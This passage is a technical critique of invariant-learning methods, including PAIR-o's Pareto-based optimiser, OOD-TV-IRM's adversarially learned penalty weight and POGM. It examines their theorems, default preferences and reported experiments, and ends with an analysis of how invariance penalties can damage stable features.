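All three are Pareto optimal, but B never has the lowest score, because it beats A only if $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5 and beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 1. A point on the straight line between A and C has the same training loss as B and a lower penalty, 0.0375. Its score is a weighted average of the scores of A and C, so at least one of them scores lower than B. The same argument applies to any part of a front that bulges out beyond the straight line between two other solutions. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) makes this objection to weighted sums in multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks, each with its own loss.

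The objection doesn't apply if every objective is convex. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) points out that trying all the weights is then enough to explore the front, and that no algorithm can outperform training to convergence with well-chosen weights. But according to *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), this guarantee fails even under the mild non-convexity of a two-layer linear network. The IRMv1 penalty is non-convex even for linear models, so IRMX can't rely on the convex result.

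Chen and colleagues argue that a third objective complicates the front and makes it more likely that the wanted predictor sits in a non-convex part. Their own proposition weakens this argument because it places the wanted predictor where both penalties are zero. The predictor is then like C in the table, and a weighted sum finds C once $\lambda$ is large. More generally, if training finds the true minimum at each weight, raising the penalty weights brings the solution arbitrarily close to the lowest training loss available at zero penalty. The non-convexity argument matters more when noise rules out exact invariance and the best available predictor has small positive penalties. Chen and colleagues expect this in practice, but they don't show that the predictor then falls in a non-convex part.

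### Multiple-gradient descent

An optimiser can avoid fixed weights by choosing new ones at every step. Jean-Antoine Désidéri's multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), from 2012, takes the gradient $g_i$ of each objective and finds the shortest vector among their weighted averages:

$$d = \sum_i \beta_i g_i, \qquad \beta = \arg\min_{\beta_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \beta_i = 1} \Big\| \sum_i \beta_i g_i \Big\|^2.$$

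It then moves the parameters a little in the direction $-d$. Unless $d$ is zero, a small enough step lowers every objective.

Suppose the training loss has gradient (4, 0) and the penalty has gradient (−1, 1). Their plain average is (1.5, 0.5), and a step against it lowers the training loss but raises the penalty. MGDA gives the two gradients weights of 3/13 and 10/13, so their weighted sum $d$ is about (0.15, 0.77). A step against $d$ lowers both objectives at the same rate. When $d$ is zero, no direction lowers all the objectives at once and the algorithm stops.

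Sener and Koltun adapted MGDA to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018). MGDA converges to some point on the front, but the user can't choose which one. This makes it unsuitable for invariant learning, because the ERM solution is itself on the front. The gradient of the training loss is zero there, so MGDA can put all its weight on that gradient and stop. If a model had already finished ERM training, MGDA would never move it towards invariance.

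### Steering to a preferred point

Mahapatra and Rajan proposed a solver with a user-specified target in *Multi-Task Learning with User Preferences* (2020). The user gives each objective a positive number $r_i$, its preference, and the solver looks for a Pareto-optimal solution where

$$r_1 L_1 = r_2 L_2 = \dots = r_m L_m.$$

They call this an exact Pareto optimal (EPO) solution. With two objectives and preferences of (1, 4), the second loss should be a quarter of the first. All pairs of losses in that ratio lie on a ray from the origin, and the target is the point where the ray meets the front.

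Lowering every loss at every step may not get there, since the target may require a higher value of one loss than the current solution has. So EPO search lets some losses rise. It first computes each objective's share of the total, and then how far the shares are from equal:

$$\hat L_i = \frac{r_i L_i}{\sum_j r_j L_j}, \qquad \mu = \sum_i \hat L_i \log(m \hat L_i).$$

The desired change in each loss is proportional to $-a_i$, where

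$$a_i = r_i\big(\log(m \hat L_i) - \mu\big).$$

If both losses are 0.3 and the preferences are (1, 4), the shares are 0.2 and 0.8 and $a$ is about (−1.11, 1.11). The solver therefore tries to raise the first loss and lower the second by equal amounts.

In *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, Mahapatra and Rajan (2021) compare weighted sums, MGDA and EPO search on two non-convex losses. Weighted sums missed the concave part of the front and MGDA landed at arbitrary points, while EPO search reached the front at the chosen ratios. Their 2020 formula, which PAIR-o uses, takes a curved path to the ray, and the 2021 paper offers a version with a shorter path.

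### PAIR-o step by step

PAIR-o starts with an ERM phase. The model trains on the average loss alone for a set number of epochs, which brings it close to the ERM end of the front. A balance phase follows, and each of its steps goes like this:

1. Take a batch from each of several environments and compute the three objectives and their gradients.
2. Multiply each objective by its preference and compute the shares, $\mu$ and $a$ as above.
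3. Turn $a$ into an adjustment direction for the parameters.
4. Find non-negative weights for the three gradients, summing to 1, that bring the combined gradient as close as possible to the adjustment direction.
5. Update the parameters with the combined gradient.

The fourth step has two safeguards. The objective with the largest product of preference and loss must not rise, and any other objective that the adjustment direction would raise must not rise faster than it would under that direction. Since no gradient gets a negative weight, an objective can rise only as a side effect of lowering another.

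The convergence argument, which Chen and colleagues take from Mahapatra and Rajan, assumes exact gradients and suitable step sizes, but real training estimates gradients from small batches. For IRMv1, squaring a noisy gradient overstates the penalty on average, so the unbiased estimate multiplies gradients from two independent batches. That product can be negative, and EPO search requires non-negative losses. Chen and colleagues therefore either add a constant to the estimates or multiply the negative ones by a negative number. On WILDS, a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, they used multiplication and treated the number as a hyperparameter, tuning it between datasets.

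Computing three full gradients also takes a lot of computation for a large network. In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues used only the gradients of the final classifier to choose the weights, and on two of the six WILDS datasets they froze the representation after the ERM phase. The notes to their code recommend freezing it for deep networks in general and tuning only the last layer with PAIR. Used this way, PAIR-o chooses among classifiers on features that another method has already learned, so it can stop using a spurious feature but can't learn a reliable one that is missing.

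### What the default preference asks for

The default preferences are 1 for ERM, $10^{10}$ for IRMv1 and $10^{12}$ for V-REx. The target is therefore

$$L_{\text{ERM}} = 10^{10} L_{\text{IRM}} = 10^{12} L_{\text{REx}}.$$

For the shape-only predictor with 10% label noise, the training loss is 0.36, so the variance of the losses should be $3.6 \times 10^{-13}$. With two environments, their losses may then differ by only about 0.0000012. With 25,000 examples per environment, sampling error alone would typically make the measured losses of a perfectly invariant predictor differ by about 0.009, some 7,000 times the target. A preference that matched this sampling error would be around 20,000 rather than a trillion.

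So the default hardly describes a trade-off. It amounts to minimising the penalties as far as the optimiser can, and only then the training loss, which is close to the constrained problem that IRM started from. This also follows from the theory. Chen and colleagues define the ideal preference as the inverse of the wanted predictor's losses, and in Proposition 1 both of that predictor's penalties are zero, so the ideal preference for them is infinite.

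The preference also determines which penalty dominates. At the ERM solution of the two-bit problem above, the products are about 0.3 for ERM, 6.5 million for IRMv1 and 2.7 billion for V-REx. V-REx accounts for more than 99% of the total, so the balance phase would begin as little more than V-REx training. Under the formula for $a$, the IRMv1 penalty should even increase, because it is small relative to V-REx. This emphasis on V-REx would be harmful in the regression example with unequal noise. The causal predictor in that example has a training loss of 1.5 and a V-REx penalty of 0.25, so the V-REx preference that matches its own ratio is 6.

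The same preference can also have different effects on different problems. For example, doubling the scale of the loss doubles the ERM objective but quadruples both penalties. Chen and colleagues suggest giving a higher preference to penalties that are easier to optimise. If earlier runs are available, they suggest starting from the observed ratio of ERM loss to penalty and raising it, which they did by a factor of 100 in their own experiments. On WILDS they tuned the IRMv1 preference separately for each of six datasets, and only one kept the default.

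### Does the optimiser earn its keep?

The most direct test compares PAIR-o with weighted sums of the same three objectives. On two versions of Colored MNIST, Chen and colleagues tried penalty weights from 1 to $10^6$, and later up to $10^{12}$, with six lengths of ERM phase. The best weighted sums did no better than PAIR-o at any of these lengths. Chen and colleagues also varied PAIR-o's preferences for both penalties, with the learning rate and the length of the ERM phase fixed. Its accuracy stayed high across a broad range of preferences, so they need less tuning.

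The comparison between PAIR-o and the weighted sums is weaker evidence that the front's shape was the obstacle. After the ERM phase, PAIR-o used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas the weighted sums used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps. Changing the objectives' weights during training also changes the path the model takes, which could help even on a convex front.

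The gap between the weighted sum and PAIR-o widened when Chen and colleagues added another penalty to IRMX, the information bottleneck, which discourages the representation from keeping more information than it needs. Mean accuracy over the two versions of Colored MNIST fell from 74.0% to 58.2% with the weighted sum, but only from 76.4% to 74.8% with PAIR-o. The large drop may partly reflect a bad choice of weight, because their protocol for IRMX gives every penalty the same weight in the weighted sum, while PAIR-o had a separate preference for each. The extra penalty lowered accuracy under both methods, so adding penalties is not automatically safer.

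A separate test checked whether PAIR recovers a known causal function. The label is $\sin(X_1) + 1$ and doesn't depend on $X_2$. One training environment covers mostly low values of $X_2$ and the other mostly high values, with some overlap in $X_1$. Within the overlap, an invariant model's predictions should not change with $X_2$. The test trained a small network on 2,500 points per environment and evaluated it on points from the whole square $[-4, 4]^2$.

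When they drew the training points uniformly from two rectangles, IRMv1, V-REx and the weighted version of IRMX recovered part of the pattern, but all three failed badly when the points came from two normal distributions. PAIR recovered the pattern almost perfectly in both cases, with mean squared errors as low as 0.06 and 0.32. They tried six preferences for PAIR, none of them the default, and four gave low errors.

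This striking result has little to do with trade-offs. The label has no noise, so the true function has zero training loss, zero IRMv1 penalty and zero variance. So does any other function that fits both training sets perfectly, even one that varies wildly with $X_2$ between them. The ideal front is therefore a single point that satisfies every preference, and the experiment tests which of many perfect fits each training procedure tends to find. PAIR-o did well at this, but neither the proposition nor the geometry of fronts explains why.

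### What Theorem 4.1 guarantees

Theorem 4.1 concerns finite data and imprecise preferences. It relaxes the exact condition, so that the products of preference and loss may differ by up to $\epsilon$, and asks for the lowest training loss among the predictors that satisfy this. Let $p_{\max}$ be the largest preference, $L_{\max}$ a bound on all the losses, $m$ the number of penalties and $|\mathcal{F}|$ the number of predictors in the class. Let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between $\epsilon$ and any difference of products, over all predictors and pairs of objectives. Suppose $\delta$ is positive, and let $\gamma$ be the chance of failure that the developer will accept. The guarantee then needs a sample of size

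$$n \ge 32\left(\frac{L_{\max}\,p_{\max}}{\delta}\right)^2 \log\frac{2(m+1)|\mathcal{F}|}{\gamma}.$$

If no such failure occurs, the same predictors satisfy the relaxed condition on the sample and in the full population. The predictor among them that performs best on the sample has an expected training loss within $\delta/(2p_{\max})$ of the true optimum.

The proof is standard. With enough data, every measured loss is close to its true value for every predictor in the class, so no predictor crosses the $\epsilon$ boundary by accident. The proof assumes that each penalty is an average over single examples. The squared gradient in IRMv1 and the variance in V-REx are instead averages over small groups of examples, so a similar bound with different constants should hold.

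The default preference makes the bound useless in practice. If any predictor satisfies the relaxed condition, $\delta$ can't exceed $\epsilon$. With $p_{\max} = 10^{12}$, $L_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the theorem requires more than $10^{26}$ examples, even without counting the logarithm. Rescaling the preferences doesn't help, because $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ scale with them.

The theorem also assumes that the optimiser finds the best predictor in the class, which cannot be guaranteed for a neural network, and it compares losses only on the training environments. The link to new environments depends on two further assumptions, that the wanted predictor has the lowest value of every penalty and that the developer knows roughly what that predictor's losses are. The first is false in the regression example with unequal noise.

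### Balancing environments instead of objectives

A later line of work applies Pareto ideas to the environments' gradients. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces POGM, which starts each round by copying the current model once per environment and training each copy briefly on that environment's data. This gives one update per environment, and their average is roughly the update ERM would make. POGM then looks for an update close to this average whose lowest agreement with any environment's update, measured by inner product, is as high as possible. A parameter $\kappa$ limits how far the result may be from the average, and at $\kappa = 0$ the method is ERM.

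POGM has no invariance penalty and needs no second derivatives, so it takes less computation than methods that differentiate through the gradients. Do and colleagues tested it on seven image datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark that trains on some domains and tests on another. POGM averaged 71.7% accuracy, against 68.7% for ERM, 68.2% for V-REx and 70.8% for Fishr, which penalises differences between environments in the variance of their gradients. These figures are for models chosen using validation data from the test domain. For one version of POGM, choosing models using data from the training domains instead lowered the average from 70.5% to 66.9%.

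On Colored MNIST, the same check lowered POGM's accuracy from 64.7% to 51.4%, almost exactly ERM's average in Chen and colleagues' DomainBed runs. This may be because, as in the two-bit problem, a little weight on colour lowers the loss in both training environments, so an update meant to lower the loss in every environment will add that weight.

Do and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Their bound on the risk in a new domain applies when that domain lies within the range spanned by mixtures of the training domains, and they expect POGM to perform worse when the test domain lies outside it. The Colored MNIST test environment lies well outside it. POGM seems better suited to datasets like VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, because the training domains there may already differ in most of the ways that matter. On VLCS, POGM scored 82.0%, against 77.6% for ERM.

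## The view that an adversary should set the penalty weight

PAIR-o adjusts its weights during training, but the developer still has to supply the preferences that guide them. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Wang, Lai and Zhong, introduces OOD-TV-IRM, a method in which an adversary sets the penalty weight. One player trains the representation to lower the sum of the training loss and a weighted invariance penalty, while the other trains the penalty weight to raise that sum.

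### The penalty as total variation

The "TV" stands for total variation, which measures how much a function changes over its domain by adding up the size of its gradient. Lai and Wang (2024) showed that the IRM penalty is a squared form of total variation, applied to the risk as the classifier varies. They proposed replacing the squared form with the absolute-value form, which is better at keeping sharp edges when removing noise from images.

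Let $g_e$ be the gradient that IRMv1 inspects in environment $e$. With $m$ environments of equal weight, the two penalties are

$$\text{squared: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_e g_e^2, \qquad \text{absolute: } \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_e |g_e|\Big)^2.$$

If the gradients in two environments are 0.1 and 0, the squared form gives 0.005 and the absolute form gives 0.0025. If both gradients are 0.05, both forms give 0.0025. So the absolute form is less strict than the squared form when the violation is concentrated in one environment.

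The two forms are zero for the same predictors. They also agree at the ERM solution when there are two environments of equal size, because the gradients cancel there and so have equal magnitude. In the two-bit problem with 25% label noise, both penalties are 0.0018 there. The analogy with edges in an image therefore seems to matter less here than how each form pools violations across environments.

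### Why the weight might depend on the representation

The goal is a representation with the lowest worst-case risk, which Wang, Lai and Zhong write as $\min_\Phi \max_w R(w \circ \Phi)$. Lai and Wang interpret the classifier $w$ as varying with the environment, so minimizing this risk guards against the worst environment. The average training loss understates the worst-case risk by an amount that differs between representations. A single fixed penalty weight can't in general correct for this gap in every representation, but a weight $\lambda_\Phi$ that varies with the representation might.

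For a given predictor, the weight that would close the gap is the worst-case loss minus the average loss, divided by the penalty. For the ERM solution in the two-bit problem, this weight is about 28 if the worst case is the worse of the two training environments, and about 426 if it is the test environment, where the loss is 0.985. So finding the right weight requires knowing the loss in environments the developer has no data from.

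Sometimes no penalty weight works. With 10% label noise, the rival predictor that defeats IRMv1 has a higher loss in the worse training environment than on average, but its penalty is zero, so raising the weight doesn't close the gap.

*Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) also argues that a fixed weight is not enough and that a suitable varying weight exists, but for the problem of correcting particular answers of a model that handles both text and images. Its training loss covers whether the correction works and whether unrelated answers stay the same, and the absolute-value penalty applies to how well the correction generalises.

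### The two players

Lai and Wang did not give a practical way to construct $\lambda_\Phi$. Wang, Lai and Zhong use a small neural network with its own parameters $\Psi$, which takes the parameters of the representation as input and outputs the weight. The problem is then

$$\min_\Phi \max_\Psi\ g(\Psi, \Phi), \qquad g(\Psi, \Phi) = \mathbb{E}_w[R(w \circ \Phi)] + \lambda(\Psi, \Phi)\big(\mathbb{E}_w|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|\big)^2.$$

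The weight network can be very large. For one image dataset, the representation is a standard network with about 11 million parameters. The first layer of the weight network maps these parameters to 32 numbers, which takes about 358 million weights.

The adversary's parameters affect only $\lambda$, which multiplies a number that is never negative, so its best reply is always to make $\lambda$ as large as possible. The paper's existence proof uses this fact. If the largest possible weight is 50, the adversary chooses 50, and in the two-bit problem the ERM solution then scores better than the shape-only predictor. The shape-only predictor scores better only if the limit exceeds about 87. The limits on $\Psi$ therefore determine the weight, which the developer would otherwise set directly.

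Wang, Lai and Zhong say that the limit holds in practice because computers have a largest representable number. A weight near that size would enforce the constraint almost exactly, and Kamath and colleagues found that errors the size of sampling noise can then leave the constant 0 as the solution. So in practice the method may depend on training stopping long before the adversary reaches its best reply. The weight at that point depends on the learning rate, the starting point and the number of steps.

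Training can also lower the score without making the representation more invariant. The representation's update includes the gradient of $\lambda$ with respect to $\Phi$, so it can move $\Phi$ to parameters for which the weight network outputs a smaller weight. Two sets of parameters that produce identical predictions can receive different weights.

### Semi-Nash equilibrium

The solution that Wang, Lai and Zhong aim for is a *semi-Nash equilibrium*, a pair $(\Psi^*, \Phi^*)$ that satisfies

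$$g(\Psi, \Phi^*) \le g(\Psi^*, \Phi^*) \le \max_{\Psi'} g(\Psi', \Phi) \quad \text{for every } \Psi \text{ and } \Phi.$$

The left-hand inequality is the usual Nash condition for the adversary. In place of the right-hand inequality, a Nash equilibrium would require $g(\Psi^*, \Phi^*) \le g(\Psi^*, \Phi)$, meaning that no other representation lowers the score while the adversary's choice is fixed at $\Psi^*$. The semi-Nash condition compares $\Phi^*$ with each alternative only after the adversary has responded to that alternative. This response cannot lower the score, so every Nash equilibrium is also semi-Nash.

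The converse fails. Suppose there are two representations, A and B, each with a training loss of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.1, and two settings of the weight network:

| Representation | Weight and score, setting 1 | Weight and score, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.4 | 3, 0.6 |
| B | 4, 0.7 | 2, 0.5 |

The worst score is 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, so A with setting 2 is semi-Nash. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because switching to B under setting 2 lowers the score to 0.5. The adversary would then switch to setting 1, the representation would return to A, and the cycle would repeat.

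This example needs a weight that depends on the representation. If $\lambda$ were just a number between 0 and some limit, the adversary could always play the limit, and the best representation against it would give a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium would be the solution of ordinary training with the weight fixed at the limit.

The semi-Nash condition is a new name for an older idea. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define a "global minimax point" by the same pair of inequalities and identify it with the Stackelberg equilibrium of game theory. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower observes the move before replying. Here the representation is chosen first and the weight second. In the table, this order gives a score of 0.6, while the reverse order gives 0.5.

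Jin and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the weaker condition with the function $\sin(x + y)$, where one player chooses $x$ to minimise it and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. There is no Nash equilibrium, because at least one player can always do better by changing their choice. But if the minimising player moves first, the other can always choose a $y$ that brings the value to 1, so every $x$ is equally good and leader-follower solutions are easy to find. In general, finding a leader-follower solution is NP-hard, even when one is sure to exist.

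Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper mainly proves that a semi-Nash equilibrium exists. It also proves that every solution of the min-max problem is semi-Nash, which nearly restates the definition. Neither result addresses invariance. In the ensemble game, each environment is a player with its own loss, and the equilibrium condition forces the combined classifier to be optimal in every environment. In OOD-TV-IRM, the environments are not players, so any invariance has to come from the penalty. With 10% label noise in the two-bit problem, the rival predictor still has a lower score than the shape-only predictor, whatever weight the adversary chooses, because both penalties are zero.

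### What the convergence theorem proves

Training alternates between a step on $\Phi$ that lowers $g$ and a step on $\Psi$ that raises it. Theorem 3 sets the length of the $k$-th step to $1/k^p$ for some $p > 1$, whatever the size of the gradient. The total distance that either player can travel is then at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k^p} < \infty,$$

so the parameters must settle down. Wang, Lai and Zhong show that they come within $\epsilon$ of their limit after about $((p-1)\epsilon)^{-1/(p-1)}$ steps.

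The proof does not show that this limit is an equilibrium. It uses only the step lengths, so it would work equally well if every step went in a random or wrong direction. In the much simpler problem of minimising $(x - 10)^2$ from $x = 0$ with $p = 2$, the steps add up to about 1.64, so $x$ stops there, far from the minimum at 10. With $p = 1.1$, they add up to about 10.6, which is enough to reach 10, but only after about two trillion steps.

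The standard theory requires the opposite condition, that step lengths shrink to zero but add up to infinity. Boyd and Mutapcic (2008), in *Subgradient Methods*, prove that normalised steps of this kind approach the minimum value of a convex function. Lengths of $1/k$ qualify, and in the example they bring $x$ to 10 in about 12,000 steps. Even this result wouldn't cover OOD-TV-IRM, which has two players and a non-convex objective. Jin and colleagues come closer by showing that, in an idealised setting, the points where alternating descent and ascent stably come to rest are local versions of the leader-follower solution, apart from some degenerate cases. But their result applies only where the gradients bring training to rest, and steps of $1/k^p$ can stop anywhere.

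Normalising the steps also removes the size of the penalty from the adversary's update. The adversary's gradient is the penalty times the gradient of $\lambda$, so dividing it by its length cancels the penalty. The adversary therefore moves as far after a tiny violation of invariance as after a large one.

The same three researchers and a fourth describe a similar theorem more carefully in their 2026 follow-up, *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*. They call the result "finite-length trajectories" and state that the bound measures each trajectory's distance to its own limit.

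The 2025 experiments did not follow the theorem's step rule throughout. Those on simulated data used the Adam optimiser and started the adversarial phase after 2,000 epochs. Within about 400 more epochs, the objective and the penalty term levelled off, and both players' parameters changed little. These results are better evidence than the theorem is that training settles in practice, though the point it reaches may be only locally optimal, or not optimal at all.

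### Experiments with known environments

Wang, Lai and Zhong ran each method ten times on each dataset. Five of the datasets came with known environments:

- **Simulation.** A stable feature agrees with a binary label 80% of the time. A spurious feature agrees 99.9% of the time in half of the training data and 90% in the other half. In the four test environments it agrees 99.9%, 80%, 20% and 0.1% of the time.
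- **CelebA.** The task is to recognise smiling faces in data where smiling correlates with gender, which also defines the environments.
- **Landcover.** The model identifies six types of land cover from satellite measurements. It trains on regions outside Africa, and the test covers both Africa and new regions elsewhere.
- **Adult.** The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It trains on two groups defined by race and sex, and the test covers all four.
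- **House prices.** The model trains on houses built between 1900 and 1950, with each decade as an environment, and the test uses houses built in the following fifty years.

The table gives results in the worst test environment, with standard deviations over the ten runs. The first four rows are accuracies in per cent, and the last is mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Fixed weight, squared (IRM) | Fixed weight, absolute | Adversary, squared | Adversary, absolute |
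|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 85.6 ± 2.9 | 86.2 ± 2.1 | 88.3 ± 2.0 | 88.8 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA | 74.1 ± 2.2 | 74.6 ± 1.7 | 75.5 ± 2.3 | 75.6 ± 1.7 |
| Landcover | 64.3 ± 1.5 | 63.9 ± 2.1 | 66.7 ± 1.7 | 66.4 ± 2.0 |
| Adult | 80.5 ± 1.1 | 80.5 ± 0.8 | 81.0 ± 0.9 | 82.0 ± 0.9 |
| House prices | 0.638 ± 0.087 | 0.564 ± 0.062 | 0.477 ± 0.059 | 0.476 ± 0.043 |

The adversary improved on the matching fixed weight in every row, but most improvements are small relative to the variation between runs. If the runs are independent, the gap between IRM and the full method is about five standard errors for house prices but only 1.7 for CelebA, so the CelebA gap could be due to chance. When an adversary sets the weight, the choice between squared and absolute penalties makes little difference, except perhaps on Adult.

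The simulation results can't come from the setting the paper describes. Averaged over the four test environments, the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time, so it carries no information overall. The stable feature is right 80% of the time, so no predictor can have an expected mean accuracy above 80%, and its accuracy in the worst environment can't be higher than its mean. Yet even IRM scores 85.6% in the worst environment. The numbers would be possible if the stable feature agreed with the label 90% of the time.

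The experiments don't isolate what the adversary contributes either. The paper plots the penalty term but not the weight, and it doesn't compare the method with a fixed weight set to the value the adversary reached. If the fixed weight did equally well, the benefit would come from using a larger weight, not from having an adversary. The comparisons also leave out ERM, the ensemble game and PAIR.

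### Experiments with unknown environments

A second version, OOD-TV-Minimax, is for data without environment labels. Its adversary also learns to divide the data into environments in the way that makes the penalty largest, using side information such as a photograph's average colour. ZIN, an earlier method, learns the division in the same way but uses a squared penalty and a fixed weight.

The gains were often larger here. In the simulation, worst-case accuracy rose from 73.4% with ZIN to 88.6% with an adversarial weight and the squared penalty. The absolute-value penalty reached only 78.1%, which counts against the claim that it is generally the better form. On CelebA, the existing method TIVA did better than both adversarial versions, with a worst-case accuracy of 72.8% against 69.0% for the better of the two.

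Two image experiments are weaker tests of generalisation to new environments. One used a ten-digit Colored MNIST with three background colours, where ZIN already reached 95.0% and the best adversarial version 96.7%. The other used NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles in different contexts. Each context supplied both training and test images, so the test contained no new contexts.

### The 2026 follow-up

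The follow-up added ERM and repeated several of the comparisons with three runs per method. These are the results for the worst test environment or group:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | OOD-TV-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, accuracy | 47.1 ± 7.3 | 72.2 ± 3.4 | 72.8 ± 0.8 |
| Adult, accuracy | 78.5 ± 0.4 | 78.8 ± 0.7 | 81.1 ± 1.1 |
| House prices, squared error | 0.642 ± 0.018 | 0.657 ± 0.094 | 0.594 ± 0.061 |

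On CelebA, IRM achieved nearly all of the large gain over ERM, but it also had the advantage of knowing each person's gender during training. The adversary made more of a difference on Adult. For house prices, OOD-TV-IRM's error was 0.594, compared with 0.476 in the 2025 paper, and its lead over IRM shrank from 0.16 to 0.06. The same group ran both sets of experiments, so such a large change suggests that the house-price result, the strongest in the original paper, is not very stable.

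The follow-up's method, ECTR, keeps the learned penalty weight and adds an adversary that gives more weight to difficult examples within each environment. It computes both the training loss and the penalty from the reweighted examples. In the simulations, the stable feature again agrees with the label 80% of the time. Worst-group accuracies in the main comparison ranged from 60.5% to 73.6%, all below the 80% ceiling.

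ECTR's training code also multiplies the learned weight by a factor that the developer still has to set by hand. In one simulation, raising the maximum of that factor from 1 to 100 changed the worst test accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points. For house prices, the worst test error ranged from 0.611 to 0.752 as the maximum varied from 0.5 to 10, while the worst validation error stayed between 0.353 and 0.354. The scale of the penalty still mattered there, but the validation data were almost no help in choosing it.

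## Whether removing spurious features must cost in-distribution accuracy

A model uses a spurious feature because it helps predict the label in training, so removing it should make the model less accurate on new data from the training environments. Some of this loss is unavoidable because nothing else in the input carries the same information. The rest occurs when an invariance penalty is too strong or has the wrong form and damages stable features. A better method could reduce only this second part of the loss, but accuracy alone doesn't show how large each part is.

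### What the spurious feature was worth

In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour is 85% accurate on average over the two training environments. Adding shape doesn't improve on this, because colour is the more reliable predictor whenever the two disagree. Without colour, the maximum accuracy is 75%, so ignoring colour lowers the maximum by 10 percentage points, whatever the training method.

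Whether removing a spurious feature lowers in-distribution accuracy depends on the mix of training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour and label agreed 70% of the time in the added environment, the usual methods were far less accurate in their worst environment than in their typical one. The gap was much smaller when they agreed 20% of the time. The other two training environments have 90% and 80% agreement, so adding the 70% environment gives colour an average reliability of 80%, which is still better than shape. Adding the 20% environment instead lowers that average to 63%, so the best rule for the pooled data uses shape and can ignore colour without losing accuracy.

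For squared error, the unavoidable cost of keeping only the features $\Phi(X)$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)])^2\big],$$

the average squared change in the best prediction. Accuracy is more forgiving, since it falls only if the missing feature would have changed which label is more likely. In the two-bit problem with 10% label noise and colour noise of 11% and 40%, shape is the better guide in both environments. Dropping colour raises the average training loss from 0.323 to 0.360 but leaves the best possible accuracy at 90%.

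### A formula for damage to stable features

In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) study the avoidable loss of in-distribution accuracy in a model small enough to solve exactly. They use the physicist Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions, which describes how a magnet loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. In their analogy, the model's use of a feature corresponds to the magnetism, and the penalty strength corresponds to the temperature.

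The model has one input feature $X$ and two weights. The representation multiplies $X$ by $w$ and the classifier multiplies the result by $\theta$, so the prediction is $\beta X$ with $\beta = w\theta$. Training minimises

$$F = \Big[L_0 - a\beta + \tfrac{1}{2}m\beta^2\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu\,(\theta^2 + w^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\,(\lambda_2 w^2 + \lambda_4\beta^2),$$

where:

- $L_0$ is the loss from always predicting zero.
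- $a$ is the task signal, the average of $XY$ in the training data.
- $m$ is the curvature of the loss, which for squared error is the average of $X^2$.
- $\mu$ is the weight decay, the strength of the ordinary penalty on large weights.
- $\gamma$ is the environmental sensitivity, a measure of how much the feature's behaviour varies between environments.
- $\lambda_2$ is the strength of a quadratic penalty, which acts on $w$ alone.
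- $\lambda_4$ is the strength of a quartic penalty, which acts on the product $w\theta$.

The quadratic penalty removes the feature completely once $\lambda_2$ reaches the critical strength

$$\lambda_{2,c} = \frac{a^2/\mu - \mu}{\gamma}.$$

In general, the remaining feature weight is

$$|\beta^*| = \frac{\big[\,|a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\,\big]_+}{m + \lambda_4\gamma},$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

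These formulas also follow without physics. For a given $\beta$, the smallest penalty over all ways to split it between $w$ and $\theta$ is $\sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\,|\beta|$. The quadratic penalty therefore acts like the absolute-value penalty in lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak features to exactly zero. The quartic penalty is a squared penalty on $\beta$, as in ridge regression, which shrinks weights but never makes them exactly zero.

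Suppose a spurious and a stable feature both have a task signal of 0.8, with weight decay 0.1 and loss curvature 1. The spurious feature has sensitivity 2 and the stable one 0.1. With no quartic penalty, the critical strengths are $(0.64/0.1 - 0.1)/2 = 3.15$ for the spurious feature and 63 for the stable one. The table treats the features separately and shows the weight each one keeps when only one type of penalty is used.

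| Penalty strength | Quadratic, spurious | Quadratic, stable | Quartic, spurious | Quartic, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.10 |

Any quadratic strength between 3.15 and 63 removes the spurious feature and keeps the stable one, though lower strengths in that range weaken the stable feature less. The fall from 0.70 to 0.56 at strength 5 wouldn't change the accuracy of a classifier that used only the stable feature, because every prediction would keep its sign. The fall would matter if noise or other features also contributed to the prediction.

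A weak stable feature may have no such range. With a task signal of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the stable feature disappears at a penalty strength of 3.0, before the spurious one. The order of removal depends on each feature's signal strength relative to its sensitivity, so a penalty can remove a weak stable feature while keeping a stronger spurious one.

The critical strength also depends heavily on weight decay. Cutting $\mu$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the spurious feature's critical strength from 3.15 to about 32, because the model can shrink $w$ and enlarge $\theta$ with little penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues fixed the classifier in IRMv1 to prevent the same rescaling.

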